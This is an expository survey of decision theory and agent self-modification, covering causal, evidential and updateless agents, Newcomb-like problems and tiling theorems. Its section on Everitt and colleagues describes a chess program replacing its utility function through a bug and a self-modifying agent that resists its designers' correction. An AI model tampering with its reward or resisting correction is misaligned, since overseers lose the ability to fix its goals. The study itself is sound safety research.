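Whether a causal agent has reason to rewrite itself also depends on what the predictor examines. According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a realistic predictor could use statistical patterns to predict accurately enough to create Newcomb's problem. If she relied on people's ages and school grades, a causal agent would see no point in rewriting itself, even if it heard about her in advance, because rewriting itself would change neither.

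### Evidential agents and unwelcome news

An evidential agent takes only one box with either predictor, without changing itself, because its choice is evidence about what that predictor predicted. It wants to change itself when it expects to learn something that will mean its choice is no longer evidence about the prediction.

In counterfactual mugging, binding itself to pay is worth $45 before the toss, so an evidential agent would give up to that much for a contract that forced it to pay. Once it has seen heads, it would not accept the contract for free, and if it had already signed, it would pay up to $10 to get out. A causal agent also signs in advance, but it has an earlier deadline:

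| When the agent can bind itself | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines it | Binds itself | Binds itself |
| After she examines it, before it sees the coin | Does not | Binds itself |
| After it sees heads | Does not | Does not |

In the middle row, signing can't affect the prediction, but it is still good evidence that she predicted the agent would pay.

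Soares and Fallenstein describe another case in which an evidential agent has much more to gain by binding itself. The agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then sends the agent a message asking for $100 million, but only if there is a scandal or the agent would pay on receiving the message, but not both. The message explains this rule.

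An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. Before the researcher makes her prediction, it can work out the expected loss from each policy:

- Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

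An agent that would refuse to pay hears from the researcher only when there is a scandal, which would have cost it the same anyway. An evidential agent would therefore bind itself to refuse if it could. A causal agent refuses without binding itself, because paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

### Does the wish to change show a fault?

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality did not produce the best outcomes. If it didn't, they say, people might hide decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, who might otherwise adopt the correct theory and do worse as a result.

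Defenders of CDT reply that for a large enough reward, it can be rational to change oneself in almost any way. Suppose a billionaire offers a mathematician ten million dollars to take a drug that will make her believe 7 is even. She may have good reason to take it, even though the belief would be false. Likewise, the million dollars in Newcomb's problem may be a good reason to become a one-boxer without making it rational to take one box.

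One answer is to count only changes that benefit the agent in fair problems. This rules out the drug, because the billionaire pays for a belief and not for behaviour. One can also require that the change benefit the agent in many different problems, which believing that 7 is even would not do.

Restricting the test to fair problems still leaves some doubtful cases. Suppose thieves avoid any shop whose owner would chase them into traffic. A shopkeeper might do well to become that kind of person if she could. This is a fair problem, because the thieves respond only to what she would do. But if one of them misjudges her and runs off with an umbrella, it's far from obvious that she should run in front of a lorry. Someone who judges whole policies may say that she should, provided such mistakes are rare enough. A causal theorist will say that she was right to acquire the disposition but would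 be wrong to act on it now. So the inference from "CDT would replace itself" to "CDT is irrational" needs a further premise that causal theorists deny, namely that an act is rational if it belongs to the best policy.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often claim one decision theory outperforms another without saying what it means to perform well. He proposes to measure a theory by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow it, perhaps through education. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when the lessons took place. Teaching two-boxers to take one box would raise their average winnings by $979,000 if the predictor examined them after the lessons, and lower them by $1,000 if she examined them before.

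A causal agent's losses are harder to defend when it could have kept its money by declining to play. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries (2020)* describes a game with two closed boxes. A predictor puts a $1 loss in the box she expects the agent to choose and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $3, it values each at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1, and if it thinks one box is more likely, it values that box at more. Either way it plays, and if the predictor is always right, the agent loses $1 every round.

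Everyone who played could have avoided any loss by refusing, so the agent can't say that the winners had better options. It would also want to bind itself not to play if it had the chance before she made her prediction. Here the wish to change is good evidence of a fault, because the agent's estimate of its winnings is wrong every time. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a two-boxer's estimate of its winnings is right on average.

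### An agent that may be a simulation

Some defenders of CDT argue that a causal agent can take one box without changing itself. If the predictor makes her prediction by simulating the agent, the agent may be unable to tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. Suppose it gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

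0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

With these prizes, a causal agent takes one box whenever it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it is the simulation. This assumes the simulated agent cares how much the real one receives.

Neal thinks that simulating a participant's thoughts is the only way to predict choices almost perfectly. He concludes that CDT always gives the right answer, which is to take two boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns and one box when she runs a simulation. This depends on a functionalist view of consciousness, in which an accurate simulation has experiences like a real person's.

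Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the idea extends. "Anthropics" here means reasoning about which of several possible observers one is, and the "ex ante optimal" policy is the one that looks best before the problem begins. In one example, a predictor is right 75% of the time. She might toss a coin, then fill box B at random on heads and simulate the agent on tails. The agent could then be the real one after heads, the real one after tails, or the simulation after tails. If it gives each possibility a probability of one third, the expected payoff from taking one box is about $332,667 higher than from taking both.

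Many predictors don't work like this, so Cooper and colleagues consider any problem in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy. Their method needs different conditions depending on the form of the dependence:

- If a polynomial with no negative coefficients gives each probability, some finite number of simulations reproduces the dependence exactly.
- If the dependence is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. As they do, some sequence of policies that CDT endorses approaches the best policies.
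- If the dependence is differentiable, the agent needs no model with simulations. It can weight the places where it might be by how strongly each responds to small changes in its policy.

They also assume that the agent can randomise and that, once the policies are fixed, the choices made elsewhere in the world are random and independent of each other. They prove that, for exact simulations and differentiable dependence, any policy that is best in advance is strongly ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs about where it might be.

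However, other policies may be ratifiable too. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who makes the choice twice and forgets the first time before the second. Dorothea gets 3 if everyone cooperates and 2 if she and Theodora both defect. If only Dorothea defects she gets 5, and if only Theodora does, Dorothea gets 0. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. This is what would happen if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. CDT endorses three policies:

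| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. An agent following the middle policy would have no causal reason to abandon it at the moment of choice, though it might still want to bind itself to a better policy in advance.

Continuity can also fail. If a predictor fills box B only when the agent is certain to take one box, lowering that probability from 100% to 99.9% empties the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that there is a discontinuous problem in which CDT cannot endorse the only best policy under any reasonable theory of where the agent might be. A theory is reasonable in this sense if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, expects that its taking an action makes each such copy more likely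 to take it too, and gives no probability to being in a situation that can't arise.

Where it works, this defence can lead a causal agent to a policy it would not adopt by rewriting itself. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's having it. If a predictor reads the agent's genes at birth, nothing the agent does later can affect her prediction, so the agent would never see a causal reason to commit to one-boxing, even though one-boxing is still the best policy by this definition.

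This requires the agent to have some unusual beliefs. If twins wear shoes of different colours, each can see which twin she is. CDT may then fail to endorse cooperation unless she still gives some probability to being the other twin. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does. This resembles functional decision theory's claim that an agent and an accurate prediction of it share the same reasoning. But an agent that might be a simulation influences either its own act or the prediction, whereas in functional decision theory one choice determines both.

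### When any action can install a new policy

So far, the agent has had one chance to rewrite itself and has always known what the rewrite would do. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) study agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. Each action in their model combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy it will use at the next step. The agent picks that policy from a list of names, such as all computer programs. The list can't name every possible policy, because there are always more policies for choosing among a set of policies than there are policies in the set. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, which determines its policy.

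How the agent uses this freedom depends on how it values the future. Write *u*ₜ for its present utility function, *u*ₜ₊₁ for the one it would have after the action, *π* for the policy it is considering and *π*ₜ₊₁ for the policy the action would install. The agent averages over what it might observe next:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E\bigl[u_{t+1}+\gamma V_{\pi}\bigr]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & E\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V_{\pi}\bigr]\\
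\text{realistic:}\quad & E\bigl[u_{t}+\gamma V_{\pi_{t+1}}\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *γ* is the discount factor and *V* is the value of everything later if the agent follows the policy in the subscript, calculated in the same way. A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on following *π* whatever it installs. A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts what its modified self will do.

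Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. To add some numbers, suppose that by its original standard it scores 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly and 0.1 if it stops trying. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant score is worth ten times its value per step, so the agents value their futures as follows:

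| Agent | Leaves itself alone | Installs "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, and Everitt and colleagues prove that always installing such a function is optimal by that agent's standard. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent takes into account what it would lose by changing.

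Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent does well by its first utility function almost by definition, because that is the function it maximises. Their main theorem shows that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every choice made by the policies it later installs is also optimal, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy could still behave badly in situations that those choices rule out.

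The theorem assumes that what the agent observes doesn't depend on which policy it has installed. Newcomb's predictor breaks this assumption, because she examines the policy before she fills the box. A realistic agent that expected to face her would have good reason to install a one-boxing policy, so the theorem is consistent with the causal agent's wish to become a one-boxer.

A realistic agent also protects whatever utility function it starts with, even a mistaken one. Everitt and colleagues warn that it would resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. The agent may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

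### Small errors that grow

The guarantee for realistic agents requires perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this requirement. It uses the same model and the realistic way of valuing the future, but allows the agent's first choice, including the successor it installs, to fall short of the best expected utility by up to *ε*.

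Suppose that the agent's later selves perform badly from step *t* onwards and lose an amount *δ*, measured at that step. Seen from the start, discounting shrinks this loss to *γ*^(*t*−1)*δ*. The first choice is within its margin of error as long as this is no more than *ε*, so the loss at step *t* can be as large as

$$
\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).
$$

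The second term is the most utility that any agent could get from that point on. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.36 |
| 41 | 6.77 |
| 45 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues show that losses can come within a factor of *γ* of this bound. If an agent can't modify itself and its choices are never more than *ε* short of the best, its loss stays within *ε* at every step. The decline is faster when the agent discounts the future more heavily. With a discount factor of 0.5, the bound doubles at each step.

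Other kinds of error don't grow this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to *ε* at each step, it loses at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*) from any time step onward. Tětek and colleagues prove similar fixed limits for agents with inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent installs only successors that are optimal by its own slightly mistaken standard, so the mistake stays the same size. But an agent that optimises imperfectly may install a successor that is worse at choosing, and that successor may install an even worse one.

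These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decline like this. They assume that the agent can make any change at any time, and that nobody steps in to correct it. The first self has little reason to prevent the decline, because the total loss by its discounted standard never exceeds *ε*. Someone who cares as much about the agent's performance at step 45 as at step 1 has much more reason to prevent it.

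## When an updateless agent has no reason to change itself

A causal or evidential agent binds itself when it expects its later self to refuse to do something it now wants done. Threats raise the same difficulty. Two countries may each want the other to believe that it would answer a nuclear attack in kind. But once a country has been attacked, retaliating leaves it worse off and prevents nothing, so CDT and EDT both advise against it. An updateless agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before the attack, so it seems not to need commitments.

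Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that UDT tiles, so they tried to provide one. The main text of their March 2025 paper contains three theorems, which they call mathematical sketches. They say an earlier self *trusts* a later one if, given some list of possible modifications, the earlier self would not prefer to make any of them to the later one. They hope such results will eventually help show that an AI system has no motive to remove its own safeguards, but they think the theorems are still far from yielding practical advice.

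Earlier work on tiling used agents that act only on proof. Before such an agent hands its decisions to a successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves will be true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own axioms lead only to truths. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes avoiding it by letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues follow him by studying agents that maximise expected utility.

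### Rewrites and effective policies

In the model, some of the agent's acts are self-modifying. Each self-modifying act *m* has a list, mod(*m*), of the policy-points it forces, and a harmless version, *h*, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing. For example, if *m* is a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, *h* is the robot pretending to do so.

Take counterfactual mugging, and suppose that the agent hears about the game a day early. It can rewrite itself to pay on heads, or it can merely pretend to. One possible policy is to carry out the rewrite, and otherwise to refuse on heads:

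| Observation | Policy as written | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| The game is announced | Rewrite itself to pay on heads | Pretend to rewrite itself |
| Heads | Refuse | Pay |

The rewrite overrides the entry for heads, so the agent never refuses. The *effective policy* in the right-hand column produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification. To find it, one removes the self-modifying acts one by one. Removing *m*, which the policy *π* performs after observation *o*, gives a new policy:

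$$
\mathrm{elim}(\pi,o,m)(o')=
\begin{cases}
h & \text{if } o'=o\\
a' & \text{if } (o',a')\in\mathrm{mod}(m)\\
\pi(o') & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The policy that remains when no self-modifying acts are left is eff(*π*). This is well defined only if the rewriting ends and its result does not depend on the order of the steps. The rewriting would never end if two rewrites forced each other, and the result would depend on the order if two rewrites forced different acts after the same observation. Demski and colleagues exclude decision problems that allow either case.

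They also assume that every rewrite works. Demski's later paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops this simplification and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation, as he explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update*.

### A theorem about whole policies

No agent would keep its properties in every environment, since someone could simply punish agents for keeping them. A tiling theorem therefore needs some assumption of fairness. The first one that Demski and colleagues use, *Policy Fairness*, is that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour:

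$$
\mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2)
\;\Rightarrow\;
E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_1)=E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi_2).
$$

Under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). The effective policy eff(*π*ₘ) of any self-modifying policy *π*ₘ contains no self-modifications, so eff(eff(*π*ₘ)) = eff(*π*ₘ). By Policy Fairness, *π*ₘ and eff(*π*ₘ) are then equally good. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, and the agent may be indifferent between the two.

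Policy Fairness is compatible with Newcomb's predictor, unlike the assumption behind the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. It holds as long as the predictor treats an agent that rewrote itself to take one box the same as an agent that would have taken one box anyway.

The assumption fails if someone can tell whether an agent has really rewritten itself or is only pretending. Suppose an inspector with an X-ray machine pays $50 to any robot that really alters its circuits. The robot now earns $50 more by altering them than by pretending to, so it alters them. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes a more hostile being, who destroys every agent she judges to be using a particular decision theory. If that theory were UDT 1.1, an agent using it would want to hard-wire its responses, so that it acted the same way without working out what to do.

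Policy Fairness can also fail in ordinary circumstances. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially unchanged. An agent that pays for its own electricity would be better off after such a rewrite, although its policy would be the same, so it would have a good reason to change itself even if it trusted all its later choices.

Demski and colleagues don't find Theorem 1 very satisfying, because a single calculation chooses all of the agent's responses. The later self only looks up its response in the policy, or repeats the calculation and gets the same answer, so no self has to trust another whose choices it cannot foresee. They also think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that selects all its responses in one calculation. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

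They want tiling results to respect the *Vingean principle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff stated in 2013. It requires a result to allow for an earlier self that cannot predict what its later self will do. Someone who could predict every move of a chess program wouldn't need the program. People rely on it because they know it searches for winning moves, and an agent would have to trust its later self for the same kind of reason.

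### Judging one response at a time

UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others. However, it can settle on a poor combination of responses, as it did with the red and green buttons. Suppose that on the first turn it is almost certain it will press red on the second. Pressing red is then worth about $5 and pressing green about nothing. If it can also press green and rewire itself to press green next time, that third option is worth $10, so the agent changes itself.

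Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. For any policy *π*,

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{if } E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\pi)\ge E_p(u\mid\pi^*=\ulcorner\pi^*\urcorner),\\
&\text{then } E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\pi(o))\ge E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=\ulcorner\pi^*(o)\urcorner)\ \text{ for every } o.
\end{aligned}
$$

The corner marks mean that the agent considers its actual policy or response, written out explicitly. The assumption is therefore that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when the agent judges it separately. The button example violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but pressing green on either turn looks worse than pressing red.

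UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination (Theorem 2). Suppose that after some observation it did strictly prefer such an act, *m*, to every act that is not self-modifying. Its policy would then contain *m*. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of that policy is equally good. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's response to the same observation must look at least as good as *m*. But that response is not self-modifying, which contradicts the supposition.

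This comes close to assuming the conclusion. The question was why an agent should trust its later choices, and Policy Coordination stipulates that those choices contain no trap that would give the agent a reason to distrust them. Demski and colleagues make this criticism themselves, saying that the agent makes a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. In the proof, the agent never considers how its later self will choose.

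### Trusting a procedure

Theorem 3 brings that reasoning in. Let *o* be the observation the agent has now, and let *o*′ be another observation, at which a rewrite could force its response. Three quantities are needed, all of them calculated with the prior:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(a)&=E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a)\\
V(a,b)&=E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o)=a,\ \pi^*(o')=b)\\
W(b)&=E_p(u\mid\pi^*(o')=b).
\end{aligned}
$$

A later self that follows UDT 1.0 picks the act with the highest *W*. Call this act *S*, for the self's own choice. If the agent could instead choose both responses jointly, it would look for the best pair. Call the later half of that pair *J*. With *H* for the set of harmless acts available at *o*,

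$$
S=\arg\max_b W(b),
\qquad
J=\arg\max_b\,\max_{a\in H}V(a,b).
$$

The agent can understand both descriptions without having worked out which act fits either of them. The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite forces exactly one response, to a different observation, and that response is not another rewrite | mod(*m*) = {(*o*′, *f*)}, where *o*′ ≠ *o* and *f* is not self-modifying |
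| Fine-Grained Fairness | A rewrite is worth as much as its harmless version would be if the later self did the forced act anyway | *V*(*m*) = *V*(*h*, *f*) |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects at least as much from "the later half of the best pair" as from the best pair itself | max over *a* of *V*(*a*, *J*) ≥ max over *a* and *b* of *V*(*a*, *b*) |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its later self's own choice is the later half of the best pair | *p*(*S* = *J*) = 1 |
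| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that its later self follows UDT 1.0 | *p*(*π*\*(*o*′) = *S*) = 1 |

In the third row, *a* ranges over the harmless acts. Demski and colleagues state that assumption for any set of options, but the proof uses only this one. It compares a rewrite *m* with the best harmless act:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(m)&=V(h,f)\\
&\le\max_{a\in H}V(a,f)\\
&\le\max_{b}\,\max_{a\in H}V(a,b)\\
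&\le\max_{a\in H}V(a,J)\\
&=\max_{a\in H}V(a,S)\\
&=\max_{a\in H}V(a).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is Fine-Grained Fairness. Limited Self-Modification ensures that *f* is the only forced response to condition on. The second line holds because *h* is a harmless act, so the best harmless act is at least as good as *h*. The third holds because *f* is one of the possible later acts, so the best later act is at least as good as *f*.

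The fourth line replaces a later act that the agent can name with one that it can only describe, which requires Faith in Joint Argmax. The fifth replaces *J* with *S*, which Action Coordination allows because the agent is certain that they are the same act. The last line follows because the agent is already certain that its later self will do *S*, so conditioning on this changes nothing. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best harmless act.

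The announced version of counterfactual mugging shows how the lines work out in an easy case. On hearing the announcement, the agent considers two rewrites, one forcing it to pay on heads and the other forcing it to refuse:

| Line of the proof | Rewrite forces paying | Rewrite forces refusing |
|---|---|---|
| *V*(*m*) | $45 | $0 |
| *V*(*h*, *f*) | $45 | $0 |
| Best *V*(*a*, *f*) | $45 | $0 |
| Best *V*(*a*, *b*) | $45 | $45 |
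| Best *V*(*a*, *J*) | $45 | $45 |
| Best *V*(*a*, *S*) | $45 | $45 |
| Best *V*(*a*) | $45 | $45 |

The updateless agent gains nothing by forcing itself to pay, because it would pay anyway. A causal agent's later self would refuse to pay, so the last two rows would be $0. The causal agent would therefore gain $45 from the first rewrite.

### Changing several responses at once

Limited Self-Modification excludes rewrites that an agent might well want. Extend the button game to three turns, with $10 for pressing green every time, $5 for pressing red every time, and nothing for a mixture. Suppose that on the first turn the agent is practically certain it will press red on the other two. Its options are worth about

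- Press red: $5
- Press green and force green on one other turn: $0
- Press green and force green on both other turns: $10

The other four assumptions hold, to a close approximation, for any pair of turns. The agent sees no gain in changing one response, but it would rewrite itself if it could change two. The restriction to changing one response also keeps a UDT 1.0 agent from replacing itself with a UDT 1.1 agent, which could change many responses together.

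Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe. They expect that later work can relax it considerably, but doubt it will disappear for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't find out whether a permanent change to itself is good, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

### Choices that don't fit together

The original two-button case violates Action Coordination. If the agent expects to press red on both turns, *S* is red and *J* is green, which is why it wanted to rewire itself.

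An agent can break the assumption in another way, by misreading its own behaviour. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unreviewed note on the theorem, contains numbers that fit the following story. In the morning an agent can prepare for a task or not, and in the evening it can do the task carefully or quickly:

| | Prepared | Not prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.2 |
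| Quick | 0.8 | 0.1 |

By evening the agent has forgotten whether it prepared. According to its prior, it is careful only on days when it has not prepared, and quick only on days when it has. UDT 1.0 therefore values being careful at 0.2 and being quick at 0.8, so the agent does the task quickly, although being careful is better by 0.1 in both columns. It treats being careful as evidence that it has not prepared, much as the evidential agent treated petting the kitten as a bad sign. In the morning, preparing and leaving itself unchanged is worth 0.8, while preparing and forcing itself to be careful is worth 0.9, so the agent would want to prepare and force itself to be careful.

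In an appendix, Demski and colleagues prove a variant of the theorem with a cruder coordination assumption, that knowing one response never changes the best choice of another. This assumption fails even for an agent that confidently presses green on both turns, because learning that it pressed red on one turn would make red the better choice on the other. Action Coordination holds for that agent, since *S* and *J* are both green. They consider the main version an improvement.

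### Doubts about the later self

Knowledge of Decision Procedure fails if the agent suspects that something will interfere with its later choice. Suppose that this evening it will choose between an act worth 6 and an act worth 0, and it sees a 10% chance that a fault will make it take the worse one. Leaving itself alone is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Rewriting itself to force the better act is worth 6 if the fault can't undo the rewrite, so the agent would rather do that than leave the choice to its later self.

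The later self must also satisfy the theorem's assumptions if it is to have no reason to change its own successors. Suppose an agent is certain today that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, but tomorrow it will no longer be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 the day after. Today's self may see no reason to change how tomorrow's self responds, but tomorrow's self may still start modifying its successors. Demski and colleagues note that any property a tiling argument relies on must also tile.

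### Early rewrites and later choices

Fine-Grained Fairness requires that forcing an act in advance be worth as much as choosing it when the time comes. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which an agent would value the two differently.

Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other person $10. They can each choose a program that always keeps its money or an updateless one that does whatever its owner's prior recommends. Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose his updateless program, and that the two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. But she thinks her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or any of the programs will do. Neither side can observe or predict the other's choices.

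If Alice deploys the updateless program, it calculates that paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4. Keeping the money is worth about nothing, because Bob's updateless program would then keep its money too. So the program pays. Alice calculates differently. She expects about $5 from Bob's side whichever program she deploys, and a program that pays costs her $1:

| Who is choosing | Value of paying | Value of keeping the money |
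|---|---|---|
| The updateless program | $4 | $0 |
| Alice, when she picks a program | $4 | $5 |

She therefore deploys the program that keeps its money. Fine-Grained Fairness would require the two figures in the last column to be equal.

Alice follows EDT in this example. A critic argued, in a comment on Demski's post *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, that updateless agents have the same problem. According to the agent's prior, a later decision may be correlated with things that an earlier decision is not, in which case the earlier self has no reason to let its later self act on those correlations. Finnveden expects an evidential agent to prefer a successor that benefits whoever the agent was correlated with at the time of the rewrite.

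Demski replied that every tiling result depends on assumptions, and that this was the sort he would expect to need. In his view, rewriting oneself early and choosing later lead to the same policy and differ only in how the agent thinks, which makes no difference in a fair environment. The critic agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it usually holds. For example, a person might decide today how an AI system will act, or a vastly more capable descendant of that system might make the same choice a thousand years later. The person's choice is probably correlated mostly with those of other people and other evolved species, and the descendant's with those of other highly capable systems.

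The critic has the stronger case here. Alice's problem passes the usual test for fairness, because Bob's program would send the same amount of money if she swapped her program for another that behaved identically. The two decisions differ only in what Alice can infer from them about Bob's program. Fine-Grained Fairness therefore restricts what the agent may believe as well as how its environment may treat it.

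Alice's choice is still reasonable, because she expects to gain $1 by deploying the other program. Finnveden points out that the updateless program would be much better if she and Bob could see each other's deployed programs. Demski regards theorems of this kind as sanity checks. He would count it as a success if UDT stopped tiling without the assumption but still chose its successor sensibly, and he thinks it plausible that UDT needs to be generalised.

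### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

Demski and colleagues worry most about the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption. The agent doesn't have to know its later act, but it must either estimate that act's value as accurately as if it did, or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

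Suppose that the agent will later choose between *x*, worth 6, and *y*, worth 5, whatever it does now. It has not finished comparing them, and it is only 70% sure that its later self will pick *x*. Leaving itself alone is then worth

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7.

Forcing *x* is worth 6, so the agent would give up as much as 0.3 to have the choice made in advance. *Tiling Without Omniscience* points out that a shortfall of this kind carries through the rest of the proof without growing, because the remaining steps are equalities. If the agent's faith falls short by *ε*, no rewrite can gain it more than *ε*. An agent that would have to give up more than *ε* to rewrite itself would therefore still leave itself unchanged.

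For an agent with coherent probabilities, the assumption is even stronger than the chess comparison suggests. If Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure hold, the last two lines of the proof make *V*(*a*, *J*) equal to *V*(*a*), which is an average over the acts the later self might choose:

$$
V(a)=\sum_b p\bigl(\pi^*(o')=b\mid\pi^*(o)=a\bigr)\,V(a,b).
$$

A weighted average equals its largest term only if all the weight falls on terms of that size. So the agent has to be certain, given its best present act, that it will later choose one of the acts that already look best. Unless several acts tie for best, it then knows what it will do, and the Vingean principle was meant to avoid requiring that knowledge. The agent also has to give the other acts some probability to condition on them, so if those acts are worse, it can satisfy the assumption only approximately.

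Theorem 3 might still apply to an agent whose probabilities are incoherent because it hasn't finished calculating. Such an agent could value its later choice as highly as the best option it can name, without having worked out that the two are the same. But the proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations, and such self-reference can lead to contradictions. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way to avoid these contradictions, but it takes more computation than any real agent could perform. Demski and colleagues see both difficulties as problems of computational uncertainty.

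## When deciding later beats deciding now

An agent that hasn't finished its calculations might want to change itself to think longer before acting. The tiling theorems don't cover this change. In the model that Demski and colleagues use, a rewrite forces particular acts after particular observations, and its effect can't depend on the policy the agent already has. An agent that makes its later self think for another hour doesn't force any particular act, because it can't yet tell what the extra hour will lead to. So even if no forced act would improve on the later self's choice, giving that self more time to think might improve it.

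The best-known argument for waiting is about gathering evidence, and it comes from the statistician I. J. Good.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0.5 or a risky one that will prove to be worth either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. If it decides now, the risky option is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it can expect 0.5 whatever it does. If it first finds out what the risky option is worth, it will take that option when it is worth 0.9 and the safe one otherwise. Deciding later is therefore worth

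0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a choice. Write *e* for a possible piece of evidence, *P*(*e*) for its probability, and *E*(*u* | *a*, *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned *e*. Whatever the agent learns, the act that then looks best is at least as good as any particular act *a*:

$$
\max_b E(u\mid b,e)\;\ge\;E(u\mid a,e).
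$$

This remains true after averaging both sides over the evidence, and it holds for every *a*, including the act that looks best now. So

$$
\underbrace{\sum_e P(e)\,\max_b E(u\mid b,e)}_{\text{deciding later}}
\;\ge\;
\underbrace{\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,E(u\mid a,e)}_{\text{deciding now}}.
$$

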